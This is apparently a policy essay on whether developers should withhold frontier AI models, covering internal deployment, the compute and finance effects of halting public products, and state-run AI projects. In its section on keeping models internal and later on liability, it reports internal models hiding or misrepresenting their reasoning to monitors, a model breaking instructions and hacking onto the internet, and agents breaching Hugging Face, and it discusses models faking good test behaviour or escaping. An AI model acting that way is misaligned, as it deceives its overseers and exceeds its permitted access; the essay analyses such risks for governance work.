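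METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the findings METR considered most informative from the published version, although METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with internal models included, the data do not fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, although someone who looked only at public models could see that pattern. He also recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate of close to 2.

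Public release would have fixed only part of this. Anyone can test a public model, but testing doesn't reveal how many copies a company runs, what permissions those copies have or how much faster the company's research has become. To learn those things, outsiders need inspections and company disclosures, which a developer can provide without releasing the model. The post is more convincing about power, because reading a report on a powerful model doesn't give anyone access to it.

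### Misuse in biology and cybersecurity

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding software flaws, which would help an attacker as much as a defender. Anthropic gave partners access through Project Glasswing. *The Deferral Trap* describes the programme's aim as letting defenders get ahead before less responsible groups had similar models.

The post argues that Mythos did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe and that Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training. This sets a very high bar for delay. A wave of attacks on hospitals would fall far short of a global catastrophe, but preventing such attacks could easily justify waiting a few months.

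How long a delay is useful depends on when attackers get an equally good model from somewhere else. After the Mythos launch, the security company Palo Alto Networks predicted that this would take six months. It later shortened its estimate, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The company has a commercial interest in urgency because it sells protection against such attackers. Whatever the exact timing, once attackers have a comparable model, withholding Mythos mostly hurts defenders who were not among Anthropic's partners.

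The post suggests that attackers have a bigger advantage in biology than in cybersecurity, because defence is harder. But a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous biology requests without depriving many defenders of help, whereas people who repair software need to find the same flaws as attackers do. This favours releasing a model with strict refusals over withholding it, provided the refusals work. It is a poor argument for publishing the weights, because users could then remove the refusals.

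OpenAI took a middle course with its early models. According to OpenAI (2024), it released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and published the full weights only after it saw no significant misuse. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 through its own servers so that it could change or withdraw access, and it learned about misuse from several years of use. Both models were weak by current standards, so mistakes did little harm. A developer could not safely learn about misuse for biological weapons this way.

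The post accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, especially for the first models that could help cause a catastrophe. It reaches no conclusion about the next one to five years. A company could always keep its public models well behind the frontier to give defenders a large advantage, but it would lose a lot of revenue and need a lot of discipline. If public models then caught up all at once, society would face several generations of progress without having had time to adapt.

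The writer thinks delay is likely to increase misuse in the longer run, because the worst weapons may come from technologies that superintelligent AI has yet to invent, and general preparedness would therefore matter more than defences against any particular threat. This argument is the most speculative part of the reply, and it gives little reason to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon now.

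### Rivals that use a released model

The writer considers help to other developers "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. Competitors can use the model to do research, or train their own models on its answers (*distillation*). Either would speed up AI progress generally and shrink the leading developer's advantage, which it might otherwise use to slow down and work on safety. The writer still guesses that the benefits of release outweigh the downsides, but doesn't estimate the size of either.

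Developers recognize that what they disclose can help rivals. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions partly because publishing the causes of its speedup might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, ETV Bharat reports. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures would help competitors judge its position, but he considered shared safety standards more urgent. Access to a model would probably help a rival more than information about it.

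Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the leading developer does with its advantage. If it pauses research to make its models safer, keeping a model from rivals gives it useful time. If it uses the model to speed up its own research, secrecy slows the rivals while the leader moves further ahead. Anthropic's pace nearly doubled while the public had no access to its best models. Its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down during part of that time, so an executive's good intentions are not enough to show that a company will use its lead to improve safety.

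As a partial solution, the post mentions releasing the model but blocking its use for advanced AI research, which Anthropic has begun to try. This would protect some of the lead but reduce one of the benefits that the post claims for release. Safety research often involves the same work as other AI research, including training models and running experiments on them, so a filter strict enough to stop a rival would probably also obstruct some outside safety researchers.

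### Keeping the most dangerous models inside

A company could also decide never to release a model that might be able to take over. According to Mills, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new models. A company could, for example, keep its strongest systems internal and sell products for science, mathematics and business that rely on them.

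According to the post, such a policy probably wouldn't last. A model capable of taking over could fake good behaviour during tests or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to keep it internal. Competition would also create pressure to release such a useful model. The model might also escape, or someone might steal it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that tests before release do little to protect a model from theft.

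Early versions of these problems have already appeared. Mills' sources said that advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the public code-sharing site GitHub. The model did not copy its own weights, so this was far from a successful escape, but it got past the company's barriers without having been released.

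In a 2026 working paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a different view of timing. He asks when people should launch superintelligence if only the interests of people who already exist count. Under many assumptions, the best course in his models is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) and then pause briefly before full deployment. He was not responding to the post, and "full deployment" is broader than public release. But his plan would create the situation the post warns about if the developer spent the pause using its new system to build the next one. A pause before deployment therefore needs to cover that research too, and Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

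### Whether a delayed release slows anything else

Delaying release could still be worthwhile if it made later limits on internal use easier to introduce. According to the post, this is "very possible", and people who support delay for this reason should admit it, at least to themselves.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI reported on November 18 that it had temporarily stopped training some systems and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. It also introduced Control Room, a system that monitors the computing jobs its models run inside the company and can stop them quickly. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. These cases show that a company can slow both release and internal work, but they don't show that delaying release slowed the internal work, since worries about safety could have caused both. In another case,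 Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public but let its own staff use it.

According to the post, several laws and proposals, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, may also widen the gap because they impose requirements before release. This criticism is only partly fair to SB 53. Maheshwari and colleagues note that it also requires developers to plan for risks from internal use and report on them, as do New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

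Its objection to legal liability now looks weaker. The writer assumed that internal use causes no direct harm, and so worried that making developers pay for serious harm would delay releases without affecting internal use. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Liability that covered such a case would give a developer a financial reason to be careful long before release.

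Pachocki's proposal avoids the problem because it would limit development itself. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes him as calling for common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* says he also wants outsiders or colleagues to challenge a model's safety case before its first use, which would normally be internal. In late November the industry had no binding agreement of this kind.

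## Would research speed up if public products stopped?

A developer divides its computing power between answering customers (*serving compute*) and running experiments, training and internal agents (*research compute*). If its public products closed, most of the serving compute could go to research almost at once, and research would probably speed up for a while. But the developer would lose the customer revenue that helps pay for the next generation of chips. How long the speedup lasted would depend on how much compute had been serving customers and on who replaced that revenue.

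### What a halt frees

Compute is scarce enough at the leading companies for this to matter. In its October 2026 prospectus for a public share sale, Anthropic said that customer demand exceeds its compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described the same shortage across the industry in April, despite record spending. One researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries, and so expected companies to value internal use more than sales.

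Chips that serve customers can run internal agents with little change, because in both cases a model reads text and produces more of it. Using the same chips for large training runs is harder. Those runs need huge numbers of chips in constant, fast communication, while chips that serve customers can be spread across many smaller sites. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks spending and computing power in AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for three to five months.

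Serving chips could do most other research, however. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the final run as the last step of a long exploration, in which developers run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. It also quotes OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer whose use of agents was growing that fast would have an immediate use for its serving chips.

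A halt would also free people, though it is hard to estimate how many. In a study of OpenAI's costs, Epoch AI assumed that 40 percent of staff compensation went to running models, the same share it had estimated for compute, and called the split uncertain. Engineers who keep a public service fast and reliable could do the same for internal agents, and executives would have fewer launches to plan, but salespeople would be less useful to a research project.

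### How much compute serves customers

The share of compute that serves customers, *s*, was about 0.26 for OpenAI in 2024, based on Epoch AI's estimate of about $5 billion for research compute and $1.8 billion for serving compute. That estimate relies on documents that investors saw before the year ended, and it excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. For Anthropic in 2025, *s* was about 0.4, based on Epoch AI's estimate from press reports of $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving. In the same data, *s* was much lower for two Chinese developers, at about 0.2 for MiniMax and 0.05 for Z.ai.

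Anthropic's prospectus provides better figures. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27 percent of it went to paying customers, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier. Free access to Claude cost up to another $640 million. A halt would end that as well, which brings *s* to as much as 0.34. (These are shares of spending, which may differ from shares of chips.)

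The share fell while Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold. The company was therefore already putting a growing part of its compute into research and internal use without a ban on its products. A halt in 2026 would have freed a smaller part of its compute than a halt in 2025.

### An illustrative calculation

If research has a share 1 − *s* of the compute and a halt gives it everything, research compute rises by a factor of

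*1 / (1 − s)*.

With *s* = 0.4, research would have 1.67 times as much compute. It would probably speed up by less than that, since it also needs people and ideas. If its speed grows with the square root of compute, research would go 1.29 times as fast.

Next, suppose that the developer's total compute would have grown 2.5-fold a year with revenue from customers, and grows only 1.5-fold without it. After *t* years, research compute has reached 1.5ᵗ in the halted project and (1 − *s*) × 2.5ᵗ in the commercial one, counting the developer's total compute at the start as 1. The two are equal when

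*t = −ln(1 − s) / ln(2.5 / 1.5)*.

With *s* = 0.4, this takes one year. With *s* = 0.2, it takes about five months.

The halted project stays ahead longer than this, because it has done more research in the meantime. With *s* = 0.4, its lead peaks after a year at about two months of research, measured at the original pace. The commercial project needs another ten months to catch up. With *s* = 0.2, the lead never exceeds about ten days.

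The table adds the two values for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The growth rates and the square root are assumptions throughout.

| Serving share *s* | Research compute | Research speed | Research compute level again after | Largest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | × 1.25 | + 12% | 5 months | 10 days |
| 0.27 (Anthropic, paying customers) | × 1.37 | + 17% | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 0.34 (Anthropic, with free access) | × 1.52 | + 23% | 10 months | 5 weeks |
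| 0.40 | × 1.67 | + 29% | 12 months | 2 months |

Growth of 2.5-fold is close to that of the whole industry, whose compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading developers have grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power increased about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If a halt cut growth from 4-fold to 1.5-fold, even a developer with *s* = 0.4 would lose its advantage in research compute after six months.

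### How closely speed follows compute

The square root is a guess, and there is little evidence on the real relationship. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate how easily compute and research labour can replace each other. In its baseline model they are strong substitutes, so a developer with many AI researchers could make progress without many more chips for experiments. An alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. In that model, compute and labour are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive.

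If experiments are the bottleneck, AI agents alone are less likely to cause runaway progress, but halting public products would help research more, because it would free chips that researchers lack. Research could then speed up almost in proportion to compute, by up to 67 percent with *s* = 0.4, until the project ran short of people or ideas. If researchers' judgment is already the bottleneck, the same chips might add very little.

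The study by Cunningham and colleagues also suggests a way to estimate the exponent from budgets. When a developer spends its money where it helps most, 1 percent more of an input raises research effort by roughly 1 percent times that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries account for about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the rest, the exponent is about two-thirds, and the gain with *s* = 0.4 is 41 percent. Progress might rise by less than effort, since teams working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The rule also applies only to small changes, and a sudden two-thirds increase in compute is large. A square root is therefore a reasonable middle value, but gains anywhere from a few percent to 60 percent would be hard to rule out.

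Whether research would speed up depends heavily on what agents can do unaided. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. In this model, better technology gets more work out of each chip and reduces the number of tasks that need people. While many of those tasks remain, thousands of additional agents mostly produce work that waits for a person. The paper leaves out limits on experimental compute, so it covers only part of what a halt would change.

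### What customers pay for

Investors paid for much of Anthropic's compute until recently. In 2025 the company had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on compute, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent 55 percent of that on compute, down from 201 percent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter.

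Anthropic earned almost seven dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent serving paying customers in that half-year. Over several years, selling access is a far better way to get research compute than closing the service and using its chips.

But Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of what would arrive in the first year after a halt would already be on order. If the company could still pay for it, total compute that year might be almost the same with or without customers. The halted project would then keep its full advantage for longer than the illustrative calculation suggests.

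Anthropic could probably meet its financial commitments for a year without revenue from public products. It had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, come to $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its recent compute spending much lower, at close to $40 billion a year. Muppidi and Hirsch also report that Anthropic must pay for capacity under its non-cancellable contracts whether or not it uses the chips. A developer in that position has a strong reason to use idle chips for research.

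The second year would be much harder to fund. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. After the first year's payments, the cash left from June would cover about seven months of those costs, not counting salaries. Anthropic planned to raise more from its share sale, but investors would be unlikely to pay as much for a company that could not sell its product. The gain from a halt might last a year or more and then end abruptly.

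Lenders could bring that moment forward. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy chips that Anthropic leases for five years. They release the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive. If Anthropic stopped paying, the chipmaker Broadcom, which guarantees most of the debt, could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. Including loans for data centres, investors put up nearly $50 billion for a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. They were relying on future sales, which a ban would end. Some suppliers could also leave. From early 2027, either side can cancel Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice.

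A halt that still allowed limited release would do less financial damage. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If a government closed the service to the public but let those five keep their access, the developer could keep about a quarter of its income. It would also have to keep some of its chips serving them.

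Besides providing revenue, users find failures that staff would miss, and Cunningham and colleagues include data from wider use among the things that improve later models. Losing this feedback and data may matter little for automated AI research, because a developer's own engineers are already demanding users of its coding agents. Recruitment could suffer more, because the leading developers have been expanding their staff two- to threefold a year, and people who take part of their pay in shares might not join a company with nothing to sell.

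### If a state replaces the revenue

If a government paid the developer everything its customers would have paid, total compute would keep growing 2.5-fold a year. With *s* = 0.4, research would stay 29 percent faster than in the commercial version of the project for as long as the payments continued. The project would get each increase in research compute about seven months earlier than the commercial version.

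Replacing the lost revenue would cost the state a great deal. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, up 45 percent in three months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* treats that as a disappointing quarter. If the state matched only the current figure, it would soon be providing less than customers would have paid. It would probably also have to guarantee the developer's debts, much as Broadcom does now, to keep lenders willing to lend.

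A state could add research compute more quickly by taking it from elsewhere. Epoch AI points out that the top developers do not use most of the world's AI compute. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain's share of world compute grows 2.5-fold when it gets its rivals' chips. On the square-root assumption, that makes research 58 percent faster, twice the gain from a halt with *s* = 0.4. By the same formula, if Anthropic had to spend 75 percent of its compute on serving people, as an opinion piece in Townhall proposes for every frontier developer, its research compute would fall by about two-thirds.

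### How much agents add to research now

Developers claim much larger gains from the agents they already have. Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

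Surveys also rely on staff's own estimates of their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues collected reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey of technical workers and about 4 times from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. They find the upward trend clear but the size of the gains hard to interpret.

Progress in the models has sped up less. METR's estimate for Anthropic was just under a doubling, but it is too uncertain to show whether the pace has doubled or whether the increase will last. Developers publish few of the numbers outsiders would need to check how much agents help, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of developers' research budgets goes to running agents.

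The difference may be partly because agents help more with some tasks than others. According to system cards cited in the same study, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Some of the easier gains are also limited. If chip software runs at 50 percent efficiency, agents can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of progress that stall when agents reach a part of the work they cannot yet improve.

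They also ask when progress would keep speeding up with no additional staff or compute. Their condition is

*r × e × c > 1*,

where *r* is the return to research effort, *e* is how much research effort grows as models become more capable, and *c* is how much capability grows as algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their rough values are 1 for *r* and 6.5 for *c*, so *e* has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. In other words, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and rising.

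Below 15 percent, a developer needs a growing supply of compute to keep accelerating. Better models normally bring in revenue that pays for more chips, but after a halt they would no longer do so, and the developer would need a state to step in. Above 15 percent, research could keep accelerating on the chips the developer already had. A head start of a few weeks would then grow into a widening gap in capability, and losing paying customers would slow the project much less.

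## Would a government that closed public products slow its own use?

Halting public products would free computing power for research, but a government would still have to decide whether to use that power. The decision would depend mostly on why it had taken control. A government that feared losing to a rival would want its own AI sooner, while one that feared the AI itself might slow every use, including its own. Supporters of state control often give both reasons.

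### Aschenbrenner's Project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of state control. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he expects that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some kind of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In his scenario, the leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The government would not have to own the companies, which might work for the Department of Defense much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

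Aschenbrenner thinks startups cannot protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what would amount to a weapon. He expects commercial competition to make companies rush past safety problems. He presents the Project mainly as a forecast, though he also calls it the only sane option.

In Aschenbrenner's forecast, AI is used first for defence, which includes protecting against superhuman hacking, drone swarms and engineered pathogens, and rapidly replacing American weapons. Inside the Project, a hundred million AI systems automate AI research and make a decade's progress in a year. Companies turn to civilian products only after "the initial peril has passed" and the world has stabilised. Aschenbrenner sets no date for this, and the government running the Project would presumably decide when it had happened. The public would have to wait for that decision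 while internal and military use sped up.

Aschenbrenner does leave room for slowing down. He writes that the United States might "spend some of our lead" on safety, and he imagines leaders wondering whether to delay a training run by three months because tests of a model's goals look ambiguous. In the same example, however, they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Slowing down is therefore hardest when leaders feel least secure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would treat a safety regime as an important goal. Without that assumption, the country might not use even a large lead to make AI safer.

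### Rivalry with China

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the logic of the race it opposes. A racing government, meaning one that acts mainly to reach AGI before anyone else, has reason to avoid rules that slow its own development and to slow its competitors where it can. A ban on public products can serve both aims, because it keeps a model from rivals without restricting internal research. Limits on internal use would slow the government's own work toward AGI.

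Other analysts expect the US government to take control gradually, a process they call *soft nationalization*. Several of the leading AI labs belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars each, which have built their long-term plans around AI. Taking the labs from them would be expensive and would provoke fierce legal and political resistance. On this view, the government will combine smaller measures as particular worries arise. It might vet staff, restrict customers, impose security rules or control who gets computing power. It would take over the companies completely only as a last resort.

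These analysts also predict that Washington will not slow frontier development without an international agreement that includes rivals such as China. It may restrict parts of AI that carry a large risk and offer little advantage. Unlike internal research, public access to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon fits that description. But the analysts also expect fairly light control of commercial products and count economic stability among the government's priorities. Their forecast is better evidence that internal use would continue than that public products would stop.

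The prediction assumes that officials see AI mostly as a source of national strength. Officials who became very worried about misaligned AI might slow down before their rivals agreed to anything. *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and argues that describing AI as a national security race helps to create the race. It draws on Nathan Sears, who argued in 2023 that governments failed to remove existential threats in the twentieth century because they put defending the nation ahead of protecting humanity. This is a fair warning against treating rivalry as inevitable, but it is less reassuring about a government that has already closed an industry to beat China, because that government would have to abandon its justification for closing it before it could slow down.

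A state-controlled project would speed up first, but state control might still make it possible to slow down later. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers the possibility that merging Western developers' computing power would give the United States a larger lead, and so more time to pause at the critical moment. However, China might centralise its own research in response, or try harder to steal the model weights. A pause could also become politically harder, since people would expect a project founded to beat China to keep going. Forethought finds the overall effect on the race unclear but guesses that the race would intensify.

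The United States continued the Manhattan Project, its programme to build the atomic bomb, after the main reason for it had gone. It had begun the project largely for fear of a German bomb, and by late 1944 American investigators in Europe had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* reports that several of the project's scientists later blamed its lack of caution on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. Its author, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, therefore wants the people who estimate a rival's progress to work separately from the people building AGI, because the builders might exaggerate the threat to justify moving faster.

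### Liability, secrecy and money

A company that sells AI can lose customers or face lawsuits when its product does harm. A state project would escape much of this pressure. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the American government for many injuries, but it excludes harm caused by officials' policy judgements. People who lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests won in court in 1984 but lost on appeal in 1987 because of this exclusion. Congress did not create a compensation fund until 1990.

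Contractors have some protection too. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a maker of military equipment is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker disclosed the dangers it knew about.

Most product liability concerns products that people can buy, so halting public products would remove much of the legal risk. If a state project's internal test harmed outsiders, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the victims would find it harder to win in court, and the project would have less financial reason to prevent another breach.

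Forethought points out that a single state project would also lack a competitive reason to sell its best systems. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access. But it could withdraw that permission at any time, whereas a company that needs customers to survive has to keep selling. State control could therefore widen the gap between the AI used internally and the AI available to the public, even if officials never announced a ban.

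Secrecy meant to keep out spies would also keep out critics. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 post from the AI Futures Project, predicts that by default only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the most advanced models were aligned. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Involving the White House could make this worse, because a president who already supported the project might see a whistleblower as a traitor. The post recommends that developers publish their internal models' test scores and their arguments for safety. It also suggests giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use.

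The post compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from most of Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, while Soviet spies kept Stalin informed. Secrecy of this kind mainly removes checks on internal and military use, since the public can see how a public product behaves. It also slows research, because researchers who cannot discuss their work freely may repeat one another's mistakes, and strict vetting shrinks the number of people a project can hire. Automated research would reduce this slowdown, because copies of a model don't need individual clearances.

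Money is the simplest reason to expect a state project to speed up, provided that the government replaced the revenue lost from public products. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, notes that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years. The same share today would be about $150 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic was earning in late 2026.

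Such funding would depend on Congress, however, and Congress can lose interest. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first moon landing. Project leaders who feared similar cuts would have a reason to impress officials and generals with quick results, which favours internal research and military use over anything for the public.

### What could slow a state project

The best reason to expect a slowdown is that a merged project would have no domestic competitors. A company that stops to investigate a worrying model can fall behind one that carries on. *Safety Features* points out that Anthropic's safety policy, as it stood in 2024, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was outpacing it. A single project could set one standard for pausing without the risk of falling behind a domestic rival. This argument directly concerns training and internal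 use, unlike most arguments about safety before release.

The argument that a single project would reduce racing is stronger if more of the racing is domestic. Forethought notes that teams inside one project might still race each other, and that competition has some benefits, since companies examine rivals' systems and publish safety research to look responsible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a project led by the United States with its allies, arguing that it would have a clearer lead than a national project and so less reason to hurry. Both arguments concern the pace of internal research, and neither gives armed forces a reason to wait, because their competitors are foreign.

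*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risks of losing control of AI and of misuse as high under light regulation like today's, and the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as moderate. Under an American national project, it rates misuse as low and the other three risks as high. Misuse, the only risk that falls, is also the one most closely tied to public access. These ratings are judgements by researchers who favour an international halt, so they are not neutral.

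The same agenda describes having fewer developers as an advantage, because a government would find it easier to stop one project than several. Supporters of government control add that fewer developers would mean fewer chances for recklessness, and that governments are often more patient than companies. They hope that Washington and Beijing might cooperate to keep dangerous AI from spreading, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons. But governments can agree to keep a technology from everyone else and continue to build it themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, helped limit the number of nuclear powers, but the combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from about 39,000 warheads that year to more than 60,000 in 1986.

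Better security is a weaker reason to expect a slowdown. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and gives this as a reason for deeper government involvement. Guards, vetting and isolated networks would make theft harder, and so slow a rival's use of an American model, but they would slow the American project only by making daily work inconvenient. A secure building may also make its owners feel safe enough to use a dangerous model sooner, though security against outsiders does little to stop a misaligned model that already has permission to write code inside the project.

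A government could also slow research by running it badly. Aschenbrenner describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 after Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939. American officials then ignored for months a 1941 British report that a bomb was inevitable, and the full programme started only in December of that year. Leo Szilard, who drafted Einstein's letter, thought official sluggishness had delayed the work by at least a year.

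An AI project could lose a year in the same way, through slow hiring or a difficult merger. The delay would slow internal use without making it safer, and might not last. Once the atomic programme had money and priority, it tested a bomb within four years.

### A board that could stop internal research

*Safety Features* contains the most detailed plan for making a state project slow itself down. Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts whose decisions would bind the project. Before each major step, the project's scientists would have to make a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. A supermajority of the board would then have to approve the step. The suggested checkpoints are before and after the first stage of training, before internal use begins, and whenever a model gets access to more data, systems or computing power. The board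 could approve internal use for one purpose and refuse it for another.

Anyone on the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could stop a training run at once. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the president could order a halt directly. The plan also sets a hard limit on how much internal models may speed up research. In Hastings-Woodhouse's example, a 30-fold speedup could require at least 30 times as many hours of human oversight. She accepts that these rules would delay AGI, because nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's.

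The supermajority requirement could make a real difference. The 6–4 vote to keep using Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would have failed under a two-thirds rule, and internal use would have stopped. The board's composition matters just as much, because half a dozen anxious officials and executives could still outvote the experts if the law gave them enough seats.

The audit in this plan is less independent than the word "audit" might suggest. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an internal audit team, possibly under a special inspector general, and a separate team that only estimates risk. Existing law would give outsiders a limited view. For example, the defence department's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the department must publish the reports within 60 days, leaving out material that could threaten national security. In a secret AI project, information about internal use would probably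 be among the first details removed.

The plan also covers only some uses. As far as possible, the board would judge technical safety and leave strategic decisions to other parts of government. It could refuse to let a model automate research but would have little say over whether an intelligence agency should rely on it. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board's remit partly to keep it from becoming too powerful, and she admits the boundary is blurred. A forecasting model might pass a technical test and still lead officials into a crisis, so military use would need its own restraints even if the board worked perfectly.

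A government can have the legal authority to stop a developer's research without owning the developer. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes private companies with shareholders around the world as an alternative to nationalization. The host government would promise not to seize the companies, but it could still ban unsafe products or stop the development of more advanced models until the companies met safety standards. A single state project might be easier to inspect, but its inspectors would work for the government that wanted it to succeed.

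### Technologies that governments closed to civilians

Most technologies with military uses were never closed to the public. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that electricity, steel, explosives and computing are all essential to military power, yet governments mostly buy them as customers. It argues that large-scale nationalization is costly and unnecessary for keeping a technological advantage. The exceptions show what can happen to government use when public access ends, but they are little evidence of how likely a closure is.

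**Radio.** On April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson ordered the government to take over the radio stations the Navy needed and allowed it to close the others. Thousands of amateurs had to take down their equipment, including receivers. Military use grew quickly. American factories produced hundreds of thousands of vacuum tubes for the armed forces. The government also helped speed up the technology by shielding manufacturers from patent suits, so that they could combine inventions belonging to rival companies.

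The Navy hoped to keep control of radio after the war, but Congress shelved a bill that would have allowed it. Amateurs could transmit again from October 1919, and the government returned the remaining private stations in March 1920. Broadcasting to the public grew quickly soon afterwards, so the closure had not left civilians too far behind to catch up.

A closure of the same length could do more lasting damage with AI, because AI could speed up the research that improves it. Radio sets could not, so the military's advantage grew only as fast as its engineers could work. If internal AI tripled the pace of research, a closure of 30 months, as long as the ban on amateur transmitters, would allow as much progress as seven and a half years at the old pace. Reopening the market would not give the public the benefit of that progress unless the government also released its newest models.

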